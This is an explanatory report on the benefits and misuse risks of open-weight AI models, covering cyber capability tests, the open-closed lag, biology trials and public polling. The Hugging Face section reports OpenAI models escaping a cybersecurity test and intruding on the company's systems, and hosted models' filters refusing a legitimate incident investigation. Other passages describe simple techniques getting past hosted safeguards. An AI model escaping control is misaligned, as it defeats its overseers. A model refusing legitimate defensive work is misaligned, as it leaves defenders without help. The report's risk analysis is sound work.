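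Share prices offer some support for his view. In the days around Kimi K3's release, the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost 35% and 17% of their market value, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Investors apparently thought a strong open-weight model mainly threatened companies with little to sell besides a similar model. But a wider fall in chip shares and the US–Iran war affected markets at the same time, so Taboga does not attribute the losses to the release.

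### Privacy

The privacy that a local model gives Gladstein's dissident also matters to a hospital with patient records or a software company with secret code. Running a model locally requires downloadable weights, unless a closed developer agrees to install its model on the customer's machines.

*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models are far from the norm in large companies but more popular in highly regulated industries. This lends some support to the argument that open weights help protect data, but these industries may have other reasons for using them, and the pattern does not show that their data is safer.

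Third-party hosting gives part of the benefit. An American business can use a Chinese model through an American host without its data reaching the developer in China (Quartz, 2026), though the host still receives the data. For many customers, a contract may matter more than location. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public administrations need documented data handling and a company they can hold liable, and a downloaded file provides neither. A small clinic with no security staff might well protect its records better by paying a reputable host than by running its own server.

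Running a model locally also removes the delay of sending data to a distant computer and back. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which a delay of even a few tens of milliseconds may be too long. A closed developer could license a small model for the drone, but the drone's maker would need the developer's permission.

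### Protection against change and withdrawal

Companies build software around a particular model and test it carefully. If the host then replaces the model, the software may start giving different answers, and if the host withdraws it, the software may stop working. AISI lists protection against these disruptions as one of the real benefits of open weights.

Quartz reported that OpenAI pulled back several new models under government pressure in late June 2026, while Anthropic and the Trump administration spent weeks disputing export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Many businesses looked for alternatives.

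A customer can keep using an open-weight model without owning hardware, because it can move the model from one host to another. A closed provider could promise by contract to keep a model available for several years, which would protect the customer from ordinary business decisions but probably not from a government order. However, a saved copy of an open-weight model contains no information about events after its training, and nobody will improve it unless the user pays for the work.

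### Adaptation to a trade or a language

Organisations can fine-tune a published model for their own industry. In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD presented OTel 2.0, an open-source language model for telecoms that it built with AT&T and Microsoft. Chen (2026) reported in *AMD advances telecom AI with AT&T and Microsoft* that the training pipeline covered more than a trillion tokens and that the project was moving from proof of concept towards commercial use. The project is an example of what adaptation can involve, but a local hospital could not repeat work done by three very large companies.

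Speakers of a language that AI companies neglect could take the same approach on a smaller scale. They could collect texts and recordings, have people write sample answers, and fine-tune a published model on this material, whereas BLOOM's volunteers had to train a model from scratch. Some governments have begun national AI programmes from open weights for similar reasons.

Hosted fine-tuning can do some of this work, but the provider decides which models customers may adapt and what data it will accept, and customers usually cannot take the adapted model elsewhere. These limits are serious for a community that wants a lasting tool in its own language, but less so for a firm that only wants its chatbot to follow a house style.

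Nobody has reliably estimated the value of adapting open models. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their estimate, but wrote that the value of open models for fine-tuning and spreading knowledge might exceed the savings they measured.

### Outside safety research

A researcher can use an API to test whether a model gives biased advice or helps with dangerous requests. With the weights, a researcher can also record the calculations inside the model, switch parts of it off, and test whether its safeguards still work after fine-tuning. AISI says that some safety research needs the weights, including some by its own Model Transparency team.

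Publishing a model's weights is one way to let outsiders examine it, and anyone can then do so without asking the developer. A developer could instead give selected researchers access to a secure copy, but it would then choose its own examiners and could exclude critics.

The industry letter compares this scrutiny with open-source software, where many programmers can read the code and repair its flaws. The comparison is only partly right. Even specialists can interpret only some of what a model's weights do, so access to the weights gives them a limited understanding of the model. And when researchers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old one. Open weights therefore help researchers discover problems more than they help developers fix them.

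It is unclear how much useful research results from open weights. Huang reports that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over three million models, but these figures don't show how much of that activity concerns safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few specific studies even of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and used estimates for open-source software and open science instead.

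### Cyber defence

Hugging Face's response to an attack in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a defender needing open weights. The company's monitoring system, which used AI to pick out suspicious signals, detected an intruder in its internal systems. The intruder was an automated AI system that turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

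The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events. To work out what had happened, they needed to put them in order, find out which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading hosted models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

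The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says this would usually take days. Neither the log nor the access keys mentioned in it left the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency.

This is strong evidence that a filter on a hosted model can obstruct a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, since it is a single incident reported by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. The company itself wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

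Providers could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. Uren says that Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security firms access to advanced models for finding software flaws. Wider schemes might have let Hugging Face use a hosted model, but the company would still have had to send its log to the provider. An organisation that cannot share such data needs a model it can run on its own machines.

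### People who cannot run a large model

Many people cannot use the weights of a large model directly. Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so K3 would not fit unless someone compressed it. Taboga adds that an organisation needs staff who can operate, test and monitor the model. He concludes that those able to turn published weights into a working service are an important but small part of the market.

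Even organisations that can afford the hardware may lose money on it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that open weights replace the price of an API with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and testing. If a server and its staff cost $50,000 a month and a host charges $4 per million tokens for the same model, the organisation breaks even at 50,000 ÷ 4 = 12,500 million tokens, or 12.5 billion, a month. If it uses a tenth of that, each token costs ten times the host's price. Privacy may still justify the expense at that volume.

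Smaller models, which Gillin says start below one billion weights, need much less, and some small organisations can run medium-sized ones. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked how a company without expensive servers could prepare for such an attack, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines. Many businesses could afford these machines, but most households could not, nor could a village school with an unreliable electricity supply.

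People without such machines can still gain from lower prices and a wider choice of hosts if they have an internet connection and a way to pay. They can get the privacy of a local model only with models small enough to run on the devices they own.

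## What open weights add to the risk of misuse

Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it and keep using it if the developer withdraws it, which helps criminals as much as it helps hospitals. When someone uses a model on a private server to attack computer networks, no host can read the requests or close the attacker's account. How much this adds to the danger depends on what the attacker could have done without open weights and how quickly defenders can respond. There is a fair amount of public evidence about cyberattacks but very little about biological weapons.

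### Protections that depend on hosting

Hosts usually monitor requests with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. When someone finds a way around the safeguards, the host can fix them for every user at once. Hosts can also ban users or withdraw the model. All of these measures require control over access, so a developer that publishes the weights gives them up permanently, as AISI explains. The developer can still protect the version on its own computers, but a person who wants to avoid those protections can run another copy.

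Developers can build refusals into a model, but people who have the weights can remove them. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Such filtering is probably hard to do thoroughly, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs. K3.1 Pro later did very well in hacking tests.

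Monitoring has caught real attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign using its models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts in an Anthropic study had used AI to write malicious software. So closed models also help attackers, at least until somebody notices. But Anthropic could see the misuse and act on it, whereas nobody keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded models. Mishcon de Reya adds that sophisticated attackers may choose open models, or other providers, to avoid this monitoring.

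The protection a developer loses by publishing a model's weights also depends on how well its hosted safeguards worked. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the hosted safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, but failed every time against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so independent researchers should check the comparison. If it is right, Zhipu had much less protection to lose by publishing than Anthropic would.

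### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a procedure for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should work through these steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how the model would help.
2. Estimate the existing risk, which is how much of this harm happens without the model.
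3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the added risk, compared with what attackers can get from search engines, closed models and other tools.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.

The analyst should also state the assumptions behind the answers. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier research on misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, they found that most studies had skipped some steps, so the research at the time could not establish how much risk open models added. That judgement concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, but the procedure is still useful.

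Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then attack browsers still waiting for the update. The model did this for six recent Firefox releases. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing and only required the victim to load a web page.

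The threat is a criminal who steals passwords from people who visit a website. Some risk already exists, because the delay between the release of a fix and users' updates is a known weakness that skilled attackers could already exploit. Existing defences include automatic updates and, for anyone who asks a closed model for help, the host's safeguards. The added risk comes from attackers who have $1,000 but lack the skill, or who have the skill but previously did not have weeks to spend on each flaw. The experiment is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about what unskilled criminals would manage, since AI researchers set it up.

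The last step makes the risk less alarming, because Mozilla could protect all of Firefox's 200 million users by shortening the delay. But hospital scanners and factory controllers may go years without an update, and their owners have no such easy remedy.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between total and marginal risk. Suppose that before the release, 40 groups a year try this attack and 25% succeed, for a total of 10 successful attacks. After the release, 100 groups try and 30% succeed, for a total of 30. The marginal risk is the 20 extra attacks. If Mozilla then shortens the delay so much that only 5% of attempts succeed, the total falls to 5, fewer than before the release. But Mozilla could have shortened the delay without the release, and then only 2 of the 40 groups would have succeeded. The shorter delay counts in favour of the release only if the release prompted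 it.

Marginal risk is an imperfect guide to policy because the baseline moves. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, releasing an equally capable model adds almost nothing to the risk, and releasing a slightly better one adds only a little. Over two years, many releases that each add little risk could together make attacks far easier. An assessor can guard against this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with the model before it.

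Developers can also misuse the idea. A company may say that a rival is about to publish a similar model, so its own release only brings the harm forward by a few months. That is sometimes true, but if every developer reasons this way, each uses the others' expected releases to excuse its own, which adds to the problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

### How far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity

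The capability lag is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. It roughly indicates how much a release adds to the risk of misuse, because an open-weight model that matches an older closed model offers the same capability without the host's protections. AISI published its first estimate of the lag in cybersecurity in July 2026, using two kinds of test.

The first consisted of 70 short tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what an unfamiliar program does, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each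 task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, and AISI compared the models' average success rates.

The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | How much earlier the closed model came out |
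|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |

AISI concluded from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models, that the lag was four to seven months. Its earlier estimate, based on internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, was six to ten months.

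AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It gives less weight to the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the testers cannot tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could attack a well-protected company. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only cybersecurity. AISI also warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

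Kimi K3 arrived the same month, and AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The assessors also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none.

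K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. An average hides this success, which matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A real network's owner might notice the first few failures, but nobody was monitoring the simulated network. The security-testing company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set.

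By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on a combined index of cybersecurity tests from the research organisation Epoch AI. Barry found that closed models had reached GLM-5.3's score six to seven months earlier. That gap, measured with different tests and a newer model, is at the upper end of AISI's range.

AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Mythos 5 was at the frontier of closed models in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so AISI judges that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones has stayed roughly the same. On one of the networks, which had real-time antivirus protection, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according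 to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is far too small to rank them. A successful attack cost about $42, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

Closed models had advanced further by then. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. If the lag stays at four to seven months, people will be able to download a model with that ability in the first half of 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from a handful of models, and one strong or disappointing release would change it.

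The lag can also mislead readers about what attackers have today. AISI and CAISI test closed models with safeguards off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, while K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. An attacker may already find the open model more useful, even though it ranks several months behind.

### Misuse in autumn 2026

Reports from victims and investigators show whether attackers are using the capabilities that tests find in AI models. On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that helps organisations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Officials attributed the rise to programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. Security professionals wrote many of these programs for authorised tests of their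 clients' defences. The agency said a program called Artex was currently attracting the most attention (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

The NCSC attributes the rise partly to open weights. It wrote that attackers combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agency did not divide the rise between the two sources, and some of these attacks would probably have happened even if nobody had published any weights.

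It also did not find that attackers were doing anything new. They exploited known weaknesses that organisations should already have repaired, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI let attackers work faster, search more thoroughly and keep going at low cost. The attacks are fairly easy to detect, although the agency warns that later programs may be stealthier. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the added risk is mainly that there are more attacks, and defenders already know how to stop most of them. They may not do so, however, since the same organisations had left these weaknesses open for years.

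Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that it was tracking dozens of hacking groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). He said that older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, work well enough for many of them. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model only the most basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. Loui's account is a reason to doubt that a delay of several months makes much difference to this kind of crime, because many attackers do not need the newest model and can keep using published ones long after better ones appear.

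The size of the increase is uncertain. On 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual report, officials had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said a marked rise had begun in September. Victims may have taken time to discover and report attacks, or investigators may have become better at recognising AI's involvement. Some security companies say they now turn clients away because they cannot keep up with the number of attacks, though others disagree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*).

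### Biology

In biology, the fear is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues tested a harmless version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In a randomised trial in a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences, overall or on individual tasks, was statistically significant.

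This trial is stronger evidence than a written test because the participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. Models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also does not show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may need help only with planning or one difficult step.

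The trial's results also cannot be extended to later models. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable in general than the closed models of mid-2025 and may give much better guidance, but they may not if the hard part is practice at the bench, which written advice cannot replace. Only another trial could settle this. The lag AISI reports is no substitute, since AISI says its results for cybersecurity do not carry over to other abilities.

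A biological attack also requires materials and equipment, and suppliers can check the customers who order them. These checks apply whichever model the attacker uses, so a complete assessment of an open model's marginal risk would have to include them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Wider access helps both attackers and defenders, so a release might still make society safer on balance. The industry letter of July 2026 took this view. Three days later, in a statement for Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, though he agreed with much of the letter and described open weights without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

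Amodei's main example is that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid-19 vaccine programme. The first of those vaccines won approval within a year, but producing and distributing billions of doses took much longer. Amodei presents this imbalance as a worry to test for before a release, and doesn't claim to have shown that it exists.

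Supporters of wide access reply that far more people want to protect systems than to attack them, and that a repair protects everyone who installs it. They add that attackers who can steal or buy access will get AI anyway, so restrictions mostly affect honest users. The NCSC has given this view some support. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, it judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both defence and attack. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

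There is good evidence that AI helps defenders repair software. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month in autumn 2026. But much of the evidence comes from closed models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Evidently, defenders can benefit from a powerful model even if its weights are not public. Such a scheme can still leave out defenders who need help, as happened to Hugging Face, which was not on any provider's list when it was attacked.

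Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. He argues that an attack either succeeds or fails, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. Defenders lack such a signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may have an intruder nobody has noticed. He also says that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to check each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon advises defenders to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising information about threats, while researchers work on making automated defence safe.

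The Firefox experiment raises another problem. A published fix protects the people who install it, but it also tells attackers what was wrong, and a model like GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn that information into an attack. Defenders therefore give attackers more clues as they repair more flaws. Large technology companies can send out updates within days and will probably benefit overall. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may end up worse off, even if the total number of flaws in the world's software is falling.

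All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, where the advantage may well change as organisations clear their backlog of old flaws. In biology, the argument that open models also help defenders is weaker. They might help scientists to design vaccines and spot outbreaks, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, whereas they can fix software with an update. Attackers also face slow physical work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025 this work defeated nearly all novices, with or without AI. Amodei's argument therefore depends on models becoming good enough to overcome that obstacle. A new trial could test this using the best open-weight models available and people with some laboratory training. It should take place before developers release much stronger models, because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone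 had a vaccine, while a company can recover from a cyberattack and repair the flaw.

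## How to find out what the public wants

Evidence about attacks and defences can show what releasing a model might do, but not how much risk people would accept in return for the benefits. That depends on their values, so somebody has to ask them. The three main ways to do this are a poll, an open consultation, and deliberation by people chosen by lot.

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What comes out | Claim to legitimacy |
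|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample of the public, often 1,000 to 2,000 people | Usually only what the question tells them | A percentage for each answer | Covers the whole public, but the answers may be hasty |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | Whatever they already know | Written arguments and evidence | Weak as a measure of opinion, better as a source of reasons |
| Deliberation by lot | A random group that resembles the public | Briefings and questions to experts who disagree | Recommendations, or opinions before and after | The strongest of the three if the organisers are fair |

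All three methods produce advice, which nobody has to act on unless an elected legislature turns it into law or a company promises to follow it. They mainly help answer the fourth of the five questions about legitimacy, which is whom the decision-makers heard.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. This finding seems fairly robust, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63%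 said the same in a February survey, with 16% not sure.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86% of adults surveyed nationwide supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is more informative than a bare question about safety would have been. Given four views of what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

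A third poll, by Harris for a political research centre at Harvard, found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word "bipartisan" may have raised support, since 39% of people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and only about a fifth preferred either one.

Other September polls had similar results. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. That is weak evidence for any particular process, because few people would side with the billionaires. The poll was also for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores,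 a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Its more useful finding may be that AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, so many of them have presumably not thought much about how companies should release models.

### Support for regulation is not support for closed weights

None of these results shows whether people want developers to keep weights private. A person can want strict safety standards and also want to download models that meet them. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may object to training ever larger models but not to releasing the weights of last year's. A bipartisan agency could restrict open weights, or it could stop closed developers from shutting out their rivals. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these leaders might want a regulator to oversee them, but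 they might also want models that the companies can't withdraw.

Longer surveys also leave out the question of releasing models. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the survey had no question about releasing models. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of 35 questions the institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June, none of them about publishing weights.

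Two of those questions are close enough to asking about closed weights that their results could mislead. One asked about export controls on "AI software and hardware" for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 64% were in favour, with 16% against. People in China can download a published model as easily as Americans can, so an advocate of restriction might count this as support for closed weights. But the question did not mention that keeping weights from China would also mean keeping them from Americans. In the other, 71% cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies, and 17% cared more about giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. That question also left out what hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose.

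The institute had done better in January 2025, when it asked whether exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal. The question included critics' argument that such a rule would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models (AI Policy Institute, 2025). This was one point among several, but it at least let respondents see the connection.

### The direct question, in 2023

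The clearest direct poll is now three years old. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute and found that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, while 23% supported it. The margin of error was 3.2 points, far too small to explain the gap. No national poll in 2026 appears to have repeated the question.

The poll's wording limits what its result can support. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* explains that the institute avoided the word "weights" because most respondents would not know it, and accepted some loss of precision. That was reasonable, but a respondent who took "open sourcing" to mean publishing a program's code may have had little idea what people could do with a released model. It is also unclear which models count as "powerful". The remaining 30% of respondents, who took neither side, outnumbered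 the supporters.

The institute is also not neutral. TIME describes it as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. YouGov did the fieldwork and the institute published the results in full, so its sponsorship does not invalidate the figures, but a sponsor chooses the questions. An organisation that favours open models might have asked whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI, and probably found a majority against that too.

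The answer could well be different now. In 2023 hardly anyone had used a capable open-weight model, but by late 2026 both large companies and criminals relied on them. These developments could have made people more supportive of open release or less, and only a new poll would show which. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which even AI experts split on a narrower question, whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

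### How far to trust a percentage

A poll's margin of error covers only the error due to chance in who gets surveyed. For a share near 50%, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) × √D, where n is the number of people surveyed and D, the design effect, accounts for the uncertainty added by weighting some people's answers more heavily to make the sample match the population. Annenberg surveyed 1,320 people and reports a design effect of 1.67, which gives 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,320) × √1.67, or about 3.5 points.

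The formula assumes that the pollster chose people at random. Annenberg and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random, while the AI Policy Institute's June survey used online panels that people choose to join. The institute weighted the answers by age, education, race, gender and past vote, but people who sign up to answer surveys may differ from the rest of the public in other ways.

Surveys differ on which generation worries more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Annenberg found almost the reverse, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports more concern among people under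 30 than among those 60 and over. The surveys used different questions and different samples, so it is hard to say which caused the gap. A politician asking whether young people favour restriction could get either answer, depending on the survey.

Opinions can also change quickly. When Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and again in summer, opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Answers about a subject as unfamiliar as model weights might be even less stable. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* lists the shifting meaning of "AI" among the basic difficulties of this research.

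One remedy is to give people the arguments before asking for their views. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) describes a survey in which respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. This is a step towards deliberation because respondents encountered the strongest objection, although they could not question an expert or hear from other members of the public.

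### Who answered the 2024 consultation on open weights

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, invited comments on what the government should do about models with widely available weights. President Biden had required the inquiry in his executive order on AI the previous autumn. The agency received 332 comments from companies, trade associations, universities, think tanks and individuals.

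Most commenters wanted to keep open models available. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* put all the comments into two AI models, which each estimated that roughly 80% were broadly in favour. The newsletter's writer thought 70% was more accurate. The figure is rough because he had not checked the estimates by hand, and he supports open models and had submitted a comment himself.

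The range of supporters is more impressive than the percentage. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers were in favour, but so were the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, which usually disagree with them about business. Nearly all the organisations that asked for restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for any.

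The comments to NTIA are too weak a basis for Hyperdimensional's conclusion that openness should be the default and that its opponents bear the burden of proof. At least two-thirds of the comments favoured open models, but about six months earlier, twice as many voters had opposed open-sourcing powerful models as had supported it. The two results are compatible because they describe different people. A software company that builds on open models has a strong reason to spend a week writing to NTIA, while a voter who is vaguely uneasy about AI does not. Seger and colleagues point out that participants in such processes usually select themselves, which gives the outcome only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

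The respondents did know much more than the voters. A consultation works best as a search for facts and arguments that officials lack, and one good comment can be more useful than a hundred that repeat each other. NTIA used the comments it received in this way. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, cites OpenAI's account of disrupting state-linked hackers who were using its models. OpenAI argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. NTIA also concluded from this case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. The chapter also cites advice from RAND, a research institute, to consider which foreign actors could build an equally capable model before trying to control an open one.

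The chapter calls the marginal risk that open models add to foreign military and intelligence research unknown. In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act if the risks grew, but not to restrict weights yet. Longterm Wiki's *Open vs Closed Source AI* summarises the finding as insufficient evidence for restriction. The advice agreed with most of the comments, but this doesn't show that the comments influenced it, since the lack of evidence would have been reason enough.

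President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. When NTIA wrote, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and the agency hoped that foreign governments would adopt them instead of paying for their own. Chinese developers later overtook American ones, and by the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open weights.

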